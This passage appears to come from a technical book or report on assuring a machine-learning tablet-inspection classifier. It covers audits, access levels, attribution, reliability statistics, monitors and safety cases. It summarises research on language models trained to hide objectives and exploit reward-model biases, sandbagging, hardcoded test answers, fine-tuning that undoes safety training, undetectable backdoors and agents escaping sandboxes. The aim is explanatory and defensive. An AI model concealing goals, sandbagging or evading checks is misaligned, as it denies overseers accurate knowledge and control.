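Researchers responded with finer measures. One divides each neuron's normal range of output into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another, which adapts MC/DC by checking whether a change in the sign of one neuron's value can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides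 a tool that calculates six such measures. But a higher score is only useful if it goes with a better model or better tests, and *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited link between coverage and robustness, one important aspect of a model's quality.

The analogy is weak because a programmer writes a branch to separate cases that should be treated differently, whereas an active neuron need not correspond to any case that a person would recognise. Photographs of 50,000 sound tablets under varied lighting might activate every neuron without showing a single crack. The MC/DC version has the same problem, since a test may show that one neuron affects another, but no requirement defines what either should do. Work on such measures continues, for example in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition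 via Coverage Test* (2025). Low neuron coverage may indicate that the test photographs are too similar, but high coverage is not evidence that the classifier catches cracks.

### What the auditor can examine

An auditor who can't read the model's logic has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Material | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process records | Whether staff assessed, tested and approved the model before release | Whether the model works |
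| Training and test data | Missing kinds of tablet, wrong labels, photographs that appear in both sets | What the model learned from the data |
| Outputs | Error rates on a sample, and particular failures | Behaviour on inputs that nobody tried |
| Weights and activations | Which model is in use, weaknesses that are hard to find from outside, and some internal patterns | A full account of how the model reaches its verdicts |

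Because employees can usually see all of this and outsiders often can't, Raji and colleagues designed an audit that a dedicated team inside the company carries out before launch. They illustrate it with two invented products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

The auditors begin with scoping, in which they establish the product's purpose, whom it could harm and which principles the company has promised to follow. The worst result for the photo booth is an excluded or dissatisfied customer, but an error by the screening tool could split up a family or leave a child in danger. In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who built what, interview the staff and start a list of possible failures. The interviews can reveal decisions that made sense separately but cause harm together, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o did.

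The auditors then collect documents, including a datasheet, which describes a dataset, and a model card, which summarises a model's intended uses and performance. If a document is missing, they may require the product team to write it. In the photo booth example, the datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the people in the training photographs were 45 or younger, so even before running the model, the auditors know they should test it on older faces. On the tablet line, they might similarly notice that every cracked tablet in the training data came from one press.

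The auditors then run tests, giving priority to the most serious risks on the list. In a final stage called reflection, the auditors and the company consider the results, and the company may decide to abandon the product. The procedure gives the auditors good reasons for choosing one test over another. Its main weakness is the auditors' lack of independence, because they work for the company and report mainly to colleagues. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts are less affected by a company's internal concerns, and they intend internal audits to supplement external ones.

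### Is it enough to query the model?

Many external auditors have only black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need two further kinds of access. With white-box access, they can examine the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access, as the group calls it, gives them the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results.

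One argument for giving auditors a model's weights is that they allow a more powerful search for failures. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a tiny change to a photograph of a cracked tablet could make the classifier accept it. With the weights, she can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the score, in about the time it takes to run the model a few times. Without them, she can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and requesting a new score, which takes 250,000 queries for a photograph of 500 by 500 pixels. Smarter methods need fewer queries, and an attack designed on a similar public model sometimes works on the private one. But if she finds no dangerous change without the weights, that is weaker evidence that none exists than if she had searched with them.

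Access to the weights also helps an auditor find abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. Safety training may teach a language model to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. According to Casper and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo such training. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can test this directly. She can also test the model without any filter that blocks its inputs or outputs, whereas queries from outside test only the model and filter together.

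Casper and colleagues also hope that activations can provide evidence that a failure will not occur. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no method could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adapt its answers to that claim. This would be stronger evidence than a few hundred unbiased answers. But an auditor can only try particular methods, and not finding the information doesn't prove that it is absent.

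*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the advantages of queries, which produce evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and expose fewer confidential details. It therefore treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. For the tablet line, a large random sample of verdicts gives a good estimate of average accuracy, and the weights would add little. The weights are more useful when the auditor is looking for rare failures or deliberate concealment.

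Developers object that deeper access could leak the weights or trade secrets, and a stolen model could be misused. Casper and colleagues propose that the developer keep the weights on its own servers and run the auditor's programs there, although the auditor might still be able to reconstruct weights from some of the results. They also propose that auditors work on site in a secure room, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities, and sign confidentiality agreements. Developers are also reluctant because an audit could reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose them to lawsuits.

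### Feature attribution as evidence

Feature-attribution methods try to explain a single output by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to it. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, require only the ability to query the model. Draft European rules for drug manufacture would require feature attributions for some models.

To explain why the classifier rejected a tablet, LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different patches hidden and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible. A large positive number for a patch means that the patch pushed the score towards rejection. The result is often a coloured map laid over the photograph.

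SHAP takes the difference between a model's score for one input and its average score over a reference set of inputs, and divides that difference among the features. It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payment among people who earned it together. The earlier toy classifier's score was 0.8 × darkness + 0.3 × roughness, so the pale chip, with darkness 0.2 and roughness 0.9, scored 0.43. For a weighted sum like this, each measurement's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its reference average.

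If the reference set consists of plain tablets with average darkness 0.1 and roughness 0.3, darkness contributes 0.08 and roughness 0.18, so roughness appears to be the main reason for the score. If the manufacturer instead uses embossed tablets with average roughness 0.8, the contribution of roughness falls to 0.03 and darkness appears to be the main reason. Both calculations are correct, but each explains the score relative to a different reference set. An auditor who receives a SHAP chart therefore needs to know who chose the reference set and why.

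Both methods can also mislead because they may run the model on unrealistic inputs. A photograph with grey squares over parts of it is unlike anything the camera produces, so the classifier's response to it may not show how it treats real tablets. A dishonest maker could exploit this by building a model that recognises altered inputs and applies a harmless rule to them but a different rule to real ones. Casper and colleagues cite demonstrations that adversaries can manipulate explanations in this way, along with evidence that many black-box explanations don't reliably identify causes. Asking a language model to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation often differs from the process that produced the answer.

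Attribution is more useful for suggesting tests than for proving how a model works. If an attribution map highlights a reflection at the edge of a tablet instead of the crack, the auditor can photograph the same tablet under a different lamp and see whether the verdict changes. A changed verdict is evidence that lighting affects the model's output, even if the map was wrong about other tablets.

### Looking for a hidden objective

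*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden fault in a language model. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the researchers first trained the model on documents about supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit such biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

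Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This result is consistent with the argument for deeper access, but only one team lacked that access, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck.

In the original game, asking the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4 per cent. The replication used a different base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Both techniques essentially failed on the new model once its makers had trained it to hide its objective.

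The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into recurring patterns, much as a crosscoder does for two models. They found a pattern that was active when the model exploited a bias, for example by adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. But they already knew the model's objective, and they are unsure whether the pattern would have led an auditing team to that objective.

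Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't search again for something they have already found. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether a team could identify models that deliberately underperform, acknowledges that one team and ten models could not provide a reliable detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat each audit many times.

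Researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used another language model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, and it needed no access to the audited model's weights.

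Tools that used the models' activations were less successful. They helped somewhat on the easier models, but on the harder ones they made the agent's results slightly worse on average. Internal evidence helps only if the auditor can work out what it means. In one case a tool correctly found a pattern related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the hidden behaviour, which was to fake solutions by writing the expected test answers into the code.

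This weakens any claim that white-box access automatically produces better audits, though it doesn't show that such access is useless. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and better auditors may learn more from the same evidence. The researchers also warn that behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than faults that arise gradually in ordinary training. Success depended heavily on how the audited models had been trained, with rates averaged over the tools ranging from 51.3 per cent for the easiest group to 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

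For the hardest group, the agent failed in nearly four out of five audits even with ten guesses. An audit that found nothing would therefore be weak evidence that a similar model had no hidden behaviour. The benchmark also doesn't show how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none, because every model in it had a planted behaviour. Such false reports are a real risk, since one tool meant to make models more honest often made them report faults they did not have.

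### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Besides training a model to deny its behaviour, a malicious developer could plant a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's verdict by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can hide a backdoor so well that an auditor has no practical way to detect it. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could later sell customers a tiny change to their applications, such as altering the requested amount by a few cents, that guarantees approval.

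One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures, as the manufacturer's release system did to identify approved programs. The attacker adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature. The model gives the answer the attacker wants if they do, and otherwise works normally. An auditor who can only send queries would have to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. This method works on any model, but the proof doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights and might find the added component.

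A second version withstands inspection of the weights. Many training methods begin with random numbers, and in this version the attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data but chooses the random numbers dishonestly. Let D be any program that examines a model and either raises an alarm or doesn't. The backdoor is undetectable if every D that runs in a reasonable time satisfies

|P(D raises an alarm on a backdoored model) − P(D raises an alarm on a clean model)| ≤ negl(n)

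Here n is a security setting that the attacker can raise, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. For large n, D does practically no better than an auditor who ignores the model and guesses, even if D is also given the training data and the random numbers.

The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, which is unproven but similar to what cryptographers assume. The second version also applies only to two training methods, random Fourier features and a method for simple networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular methods, including those that produce large language models. The theorem rules out a general test that could clear any model from any supplier. It does not suggest that ordinary models contain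 such backdoors, because it assumes a skilled attacker who controls the training.

Backdoors are commonly planted by poisoning the training data. For instance, a dishonest contractor might label photographs of marked, cracked tablets "good". Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that when a backdoor enters a model only through such labels, its trigger can't be protected in the way a cryptographic key is. The attacker's training program has to learn the trigger from a certain number of labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of examples can run the same program and learn it too.

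Poisoned models are still hard to audit, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and an auditor who has never seen the mark has none. Kaneko's result therefore helps most after an incident, when investigators have collected some tablets that wrongly passed.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to remove the threat of a backdoor without detecting it. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. The auditor can instead verify the training, but she has to supply the random numbers herself or obtain them from several parties who are unlikely all to be dishonest. If the developer chose the numbers, an exact repeat of the training would reproduce any backdoor, and the hashes of the two weights files would still match.

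### Volkswagen and the recognised test

Some language models show signs of recognising tests, but conventional software did this much earlier. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a laboratory test on rollers. During a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

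Programmers had written the rule, and anyone with the source code could in principle have found it. But the regulators relied on a standard laboratory test, and the cars passed. Researchers found the discrepancy after they put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. An auditor can use the same approach without reading any weights. On the tablet line, she could secretly mark 200 cracked tablets and mix them into normal production over several weeks. This works only if nothing, including the mark, the timing and the behaviour of the staff, distinguishes the test from ordinary work.

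### Auditing the developer

An audit of one model may miss the main risk if the company runs others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine the whole of any company that develops the most capable AI models. They point out that a developer may have internal versions, customer-specific versions and tools with wider permissions than its public product. An audit of the public chatbot could be accurate and still give a false impression of the company. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction.

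It defines four levels of assurance, which tell readers of an audit report how much they can rely on it:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several versions of a system, with some internal information | Achievable |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, internal documents, and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
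| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Systems, hardware and management in enough depth to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum and the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these two levels may find honest mistakes but are less likely to find fraud, so a developer could hide a backdoor or an undeclared model and still pass an audit at the highest level now available.

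An audit's conclusions also expire, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. For a language model, a new system prompt or a looser filter could be enough to make the report lapse. Detecting such changes requires the kind of configuration monitoring that companies use for their own baselines, with the results sent to the auditor.

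Some laws already require audits of AI systems. New York City, for instance, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. But the value of such requirements depends on the standards that the audits must meet, and Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits in early 2024. They warn that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators unjustified confidence and lets a developer appear careful with little effort.

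Auditors' independence is also in dispute, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have experience of auditing but also stand to benefit from more of it.

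The proposal includes a body to oversee auditors, like the one the United States created for financial auditing after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could punish auditors who ignore obvious problems, but it could not enable them to find a hidden objective that present methods usually miss.

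## How is risk analysed when a model's failures cannot be listed in advance?

Tests and audits will not find every fault in the classifier, so the manufacturer also has to work out what harm the remaining faults could do and how to limit it. For ordinary equipment, engineers usually start by listing the ways each part can fail.

### Listing the failures of the written rule

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take one part of a system at a time and write down how it could fail, what would happen, and what would prevent or reveal the failure. For the tablet line under the written rule, a few rows might look like this:

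| Part | How it could fail | Effect | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Grows dimmer | Sound tablets look dark, so the rule rejects them | Alarm on the rejection rate |
| Area measurement | Counts a speck split by a reflection as two small ones | The rule accepts a defective tablet | A test photograph of such a speck |
| Limit | Someone enters 4.0 instead of 0.4 mm² | The rule accepts most defective tablets | A test at 0.45 mm² and the nightly hash check |
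| Ejector | Receives the signal too late | A defective tablet stays on the belt | A sensor behind the ejector |

Many companies score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. This helps to sort a long list, but it can mislead. If the late ejector signal scores 9, 2 and 2 and the dim lamp scores 2, 6 and 3, both products are 36, although only the ejector fault could harm a patient. A sensible company therefore acts on every row with a high severity score, however low the product of its scores.

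An FMEA considers one failure at a time, whereas a fault tree starts from a harmful event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A tablet with a large speck reaches packaging if the rule accepts it, or if the ejector fails and the sensor behind it does not notice. Suppose the rule wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 such tablets, the ejector misses 1 in 5,000 and the sensor overlooks 1 in 100 of those. The probability of the harmful event is then about

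1/10,000 + (1/5,000 × 1/100) = 0.000102

Nearly all of this risk comes from the rule, so a better ejector would hardly reduce it. The manufacturer can get the ejector's failure probability from maintenance records, but no such records exist for the probability that the rule contains an undiscovered bug.

### Integrity levels

Safety standards handle this gap by prescribing more rigorous work for software whose failure would be more dangerous. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that operates continuously, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and level 4 less than one in 100 million. Engineers can show that the hardware meets its target by combining the failure rates of its components. For software, the standard mainly lists development and testing techniques and recommends them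 more strongly at higher levels.

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that cannot affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, including modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), while level D has 26 and level E has none.

The standards take this approach because software failures come from design faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a mechanical engineer can partly choose how reliable a component will be, for instance by making it stronger than necessary. Programmers cannot add a margin of strength in this way. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that works for inputs of nine and ten may still fail at nine and a half.

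A failure rate is still meaningful. The same input always triggers the same bug, but nobody knows when that input will arrive, so failures look random in use. People disagree about whether the rate can be measured well enough. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data because its writers had no confidence in the results.

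Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, find this unsatisfactory. They see little hard evidence that the recommended practices work, and say that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what compliance shows about a system's dependability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

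### How little failure-free testing proves

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of independent trials. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. If the classifier catches all of 300 randomly chosen cracked tablets, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses less than 1 per cent of cracked tablets. The release gate's Hoeffding-based formula requires a much larger sample, but the 3/n bound holds only if the classifier misses none of the sampled tablets. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

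The same rule applies to hours of operation:

| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, at most | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence, on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that such a strict requirement can be sensible, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. But testing whether a system meets it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running day and night.

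Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

Finding and repairing faults during testing does not solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command-and-control system in which the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution. Each repair may also introduce a new fault.

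They also calculate what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should believe after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of running for another million. An observer needs strong reasons beyond the test itself to believe the system will run that long without failing.

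Slow systems are an exception because tests can run faster than inputs arrive in use. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's requirement takes about 1.3 years of testing instead of over a million years. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computers had made long simulated tests practical, but the test equipment or the program that marks the answers may then be the weak point. On the tablet line, software could process 3 million test photographs fairly quickly, but experts would need 25,000 hours to label them at 30 seconds each.

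### What ordinary software relies on instead

These limits apply to all software. Nobody has shown by testing alone that an airliner's flight-control program fails less than once in a billion hours. Its makers also rely on evidence about the design. Reviewers read the code, engineers trace each part to a requirement, and sometimes a mathematical proof shows that the code meets its specification. The makers also keep critical parts simple and change trusted designs in small steps.

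Past success and formal proof also provide limited evidence. Assuming no earlier knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method's next product will meet its reliability target at (n + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of earlier products, all of which met theirs. After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure, far above one in a billion. A proof covers only the formal description of the system and its surroundings, so it would not have revealed that some harmful chips are pale. People's confidence in ordinary critical software therefore rests partly on judgement.

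Even so, the learned model mostly lacks this design evidence, so its makers have to get more of their confidence from testing, which reaches its limits before other kinds of evidence do.

When a system needs to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate, Littlewood and Strigini see three honest choices: use it with limited confidence, don't use it, or openly accept a weaker requirement as a political and social decision. The third choice may be enough for the tablet line. Human inspectors also miss cracks, so a requirement of one miss in 100 or 1,000 could improve on their performance and still be testable.

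### The classifier's empty cells

Here is part of the same analysis for the classifier:

| How it could fail | Cause | How often | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the wrong weights | Technician's mistake | Rarely, judging by release records | Hash check |
| Misses a familiar kind of crack | The crack resembles an embossed line | About 1 in 200, measured on the test set | Test before each release |
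| Misjudges an unfamiliar tablet | No training photograph resembles it | Unknown | Checks for differences that someone anticipated |
| Relies on a shortcut | An irrelevant detail went with cracks in the training photographs | Unknown | Unknown while the two still go together |
| Makes a confident error | Often unknown | Unknown outside the test set | Nothing, if staff recheck only doubtful cases |

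The first two rows are as complete as any row for the written rule. The third stands for an open-ended set of cases that might include a blue coating, a hair on the lens or half a tablet. Engineers could also forget the blue coating when they analyse the written rule, but once someone mentions it, they can work out that the rule will reject a dark blue tablet because the tablet is one large dark area. With the classifier, they have to photograph some blue tablets and run it on the images to find out what it does.

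Shortcuts are harder to find because they can make test results look good. Suppose nearly all the cracked tablets in the collection came from one press, which also leaves a faint ring on its tablets. During training, the ring predicts the label "defective" as well as the crack does, and it may be easier to detect. A classifier that relies on the ring will score well on test photographs from the same collection, but it will miss cracks when another press begins to produce them.

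A common safeguard is to have the classifier pass doubtful cases to a person, but this misses confident errors. In a classifier that adds up weighted measurements, the score depends on how far a photograph lies from the boundary between "accept" and "reject", not on how many similar photographs were in the training data. A photograph of an unusual tablet can therefore lie far from the boundary and get an extreme score. The manufacturer can check on its test set that tablets with a 90 per cent score are defective about 90 per cent of the time, but that result does not apply to tablets unlike those in the set.

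The effects of a failure in the classifier are much easier to list than the causes. The classifier can only accept or reject a tablet, so its only possible errors are accepting a defective one and rejecting a sound one. Engineers can plan for both errors without knowing why they happen. An agent that writes messages and runs commands can have far more effects, and a list of them may be as incomplete as the list of causes.

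### Two attempts to adapt the analysis

ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, extends the car industry's safety analysis to AI. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A car maker starts from a hazard on the road and derives safety requirements for the learned component. The maker then analyses what could make the component violate those requirements, including gaps in the training data, and monitors the component after release.

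AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, gives more detailed steps. On the tablet line, the manufacturer would first define the classifier's role and surroundings. It would then turn the hazard of a cracked tablet reaching a patient into requirements, such as a minimum detection rate under every lamp setting in use. It would also set requirements for the photographs, justify its training choices, test the result separately from development, and plan for errors after installation. At each stage, it would fill in a template that links the evidence to a claim.

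Both methods replace some unknown causes with conditions that engineers can check. Although nobody can list every shortcut, the manufacturer can require at least 300 cracked tablets from each press. This would make a shortcut based on one press less likely and easier to detect.

This helps only with conditions that someone has named. Salay and Czarnecki's argument that a training set cannot replace a specification still applies, because a dataset complete for six presses and four lamp settings may lack the blue coating. Littlewood and Strigini's complaint about IEC 61508 also applies to AMLAS, since following either one does not yield a failure rate. AMLAS suits a model with a defined task and labelled examples much better than a general language model that customers use for purposes its maker never considered.

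Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on the rest of the system. If engineers can't establish that the classifier is safe, they can try to make its errors less harmful.

### Containing the errors

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a system's inputs or outputs during operation and can override them. The manufacturer could use one to measure the colour and brightness of each photograph and eject any tablet whose photograph falls outside the range covered in training. This would catch the blue coating but not a shortcut, because the photographs on which the model uses a shortcut look normal.

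The old written rule can serve as a simple, trusted fallback. If the line ejects every tablet that either the rule or the classifier rejects, it will catch at least as many dark specks as before, even if the classifier is useless. The fallback does not help with pale cracks, because the rule never detected them.

Hard limits restrict what the system can do, regardless of what its model computes. A tablet inspection line, for example, might stop if the rejection rate falls below 0.5 per cent or rises above 3 per cent. This guards against a classifier that suddenly accepts everything. But cracked tablets are so rare that missing all of them would hardly change the rejection rate, so the line would keep running.

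Staged release and rollback help with failures that no one listed, because they limit how many people or tablets a new version can affect before someone notices the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that the company first gave to a limited group of its staff. The staff saw kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, so the company paused access. Before restoring limited access, it added new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. This worked because staff could see the failures. It would work less well on the tablet line, where nobody notices a missed crack.

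### When two checks fail together

Suppose the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 cracked tablets and the manufacturer adds a second check that also misses 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the same tablet with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

But the second factor should be the chance that the second check misses a cracked tablet given that the first has missed it. If that chance is one in two, the pair misses 1 in 2,000 cracked tablets, so the second check only halves the risk.

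The checks may fail together even if different people built them, because some tablets are harder to check than others. Say that 1 per cent of cracks are very faint, and each check misses a tenth of the faint ones and none of the rest. Each check then misses 1 in 1,000 cracks overall. Even if chance alone decides which faint cracks each check misses, 1 per cent of the faint ones get past both, or 1 in 10,000 of all cracks. That is a hundred times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 calculated by assuming that the checks fail independently.

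Engineers once hoped to make ordinary software extremely reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that a version failed on average on 0.07 per cent of inputs.

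If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs. They rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, and other researchers' experiments confirmed the finding. Littlewood and Strigini note that several versions were still better than one, but the improvement was much smaller than independence would imply.

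The experiment involved programs that failed often enough for researchers to observe shared failures, so it cannot establish how often extremely reliable programs would fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, shared failures would occur around once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, the system would be about a thousand times less safe than calculated, yet a 100-year test would probably show no shared failure.

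Two classifiers trained on the same photographs are likely to have more in common than two teams of students did, including every gap and wrong label in the collection. A check that uses a different physical principle, such as weighing each tablet to detect missing material, is more likely to fail on different tablets. The manufacturer should still measure how often both checks miss the same defective tablet.

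*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains another way to address the problem, which Littlewood worked on with John Rushby. The approach pairs a complex component with one so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex component fails on a share p of cases and the chance that the simple one contains any fault is q, the chance that both fail on a given case is at most p × q. This multiplication is sounder than the earlier one because whether the simple component contains a fault does not depend on which case arrives.

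For example, if the classifier misses 1 in 1,000 tablets with large specks, and engineers put the chance of any fault in the written rule at 1 per cent, the chance that both miss such a tablet is at most 1 in 100,000. The engineers still have to justify the 1 per cent, and "no faults" means only that the rule does what its specification requires.

### Where containment is weak

All of these measures work best when the system has a safe default action that loses little. If a monitor wrongly ejects 0.1 per cent of 200,000 tablets in a shift, the manufacturer loses 200 tablets. A car on a motorway cannot simply stop when its monitor gives an uncertain result, and an aircraft has to keep flying. A model that advises patients may also cause harm by refusing to answer.

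Containment is also weak when checking an output is as hard as producing it. A simple program can confirm that the reject count in a batch report matches the database, but not that a tablet has no cracks, because that is the problem the manufacturer bought the classifier to solve. That check would need another learned model, which would also miss some kinds of cracks.

Capable agents also make risk harder to analyse because they may search for a way past the checks. Multiplying the checks' failure rates assumes that cases arrive without regard to where the checks are weak, but an agent that tries thousands of approaches may find one that defeats them all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws on the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to warn against relying on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone. The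 company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them in most settings and has its strongest models look for escape routes.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It combines risk tables, test results and monitors, which do not by themselves establish that a system is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and discusses how to apply them to the most capable AI systems.

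For the tablet line, the main claim might be that the classifier is acceptably safe for white tablets from six named presses. One supporting claim is that it misses less than 1 per cent of cracks, with the 300-tablet test as evidence. Another is that the monitor ejects tablets of any other colour. The argument also has to include its assumptions, for example that the cracks in the test resemble those made in production. A reviewer who learns that technicians made the test cracks with pliers can then see that the claim about missed cracks is in doubt.

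This corrects a weakness of standards that mainly prescribe process. The US National Academies warn that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software, and call for explicit claims about dependability and more attention to assumptions about the environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that companies building the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so.

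But people who want to finish a project can also write a persuasive argument for a conclusion they have already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

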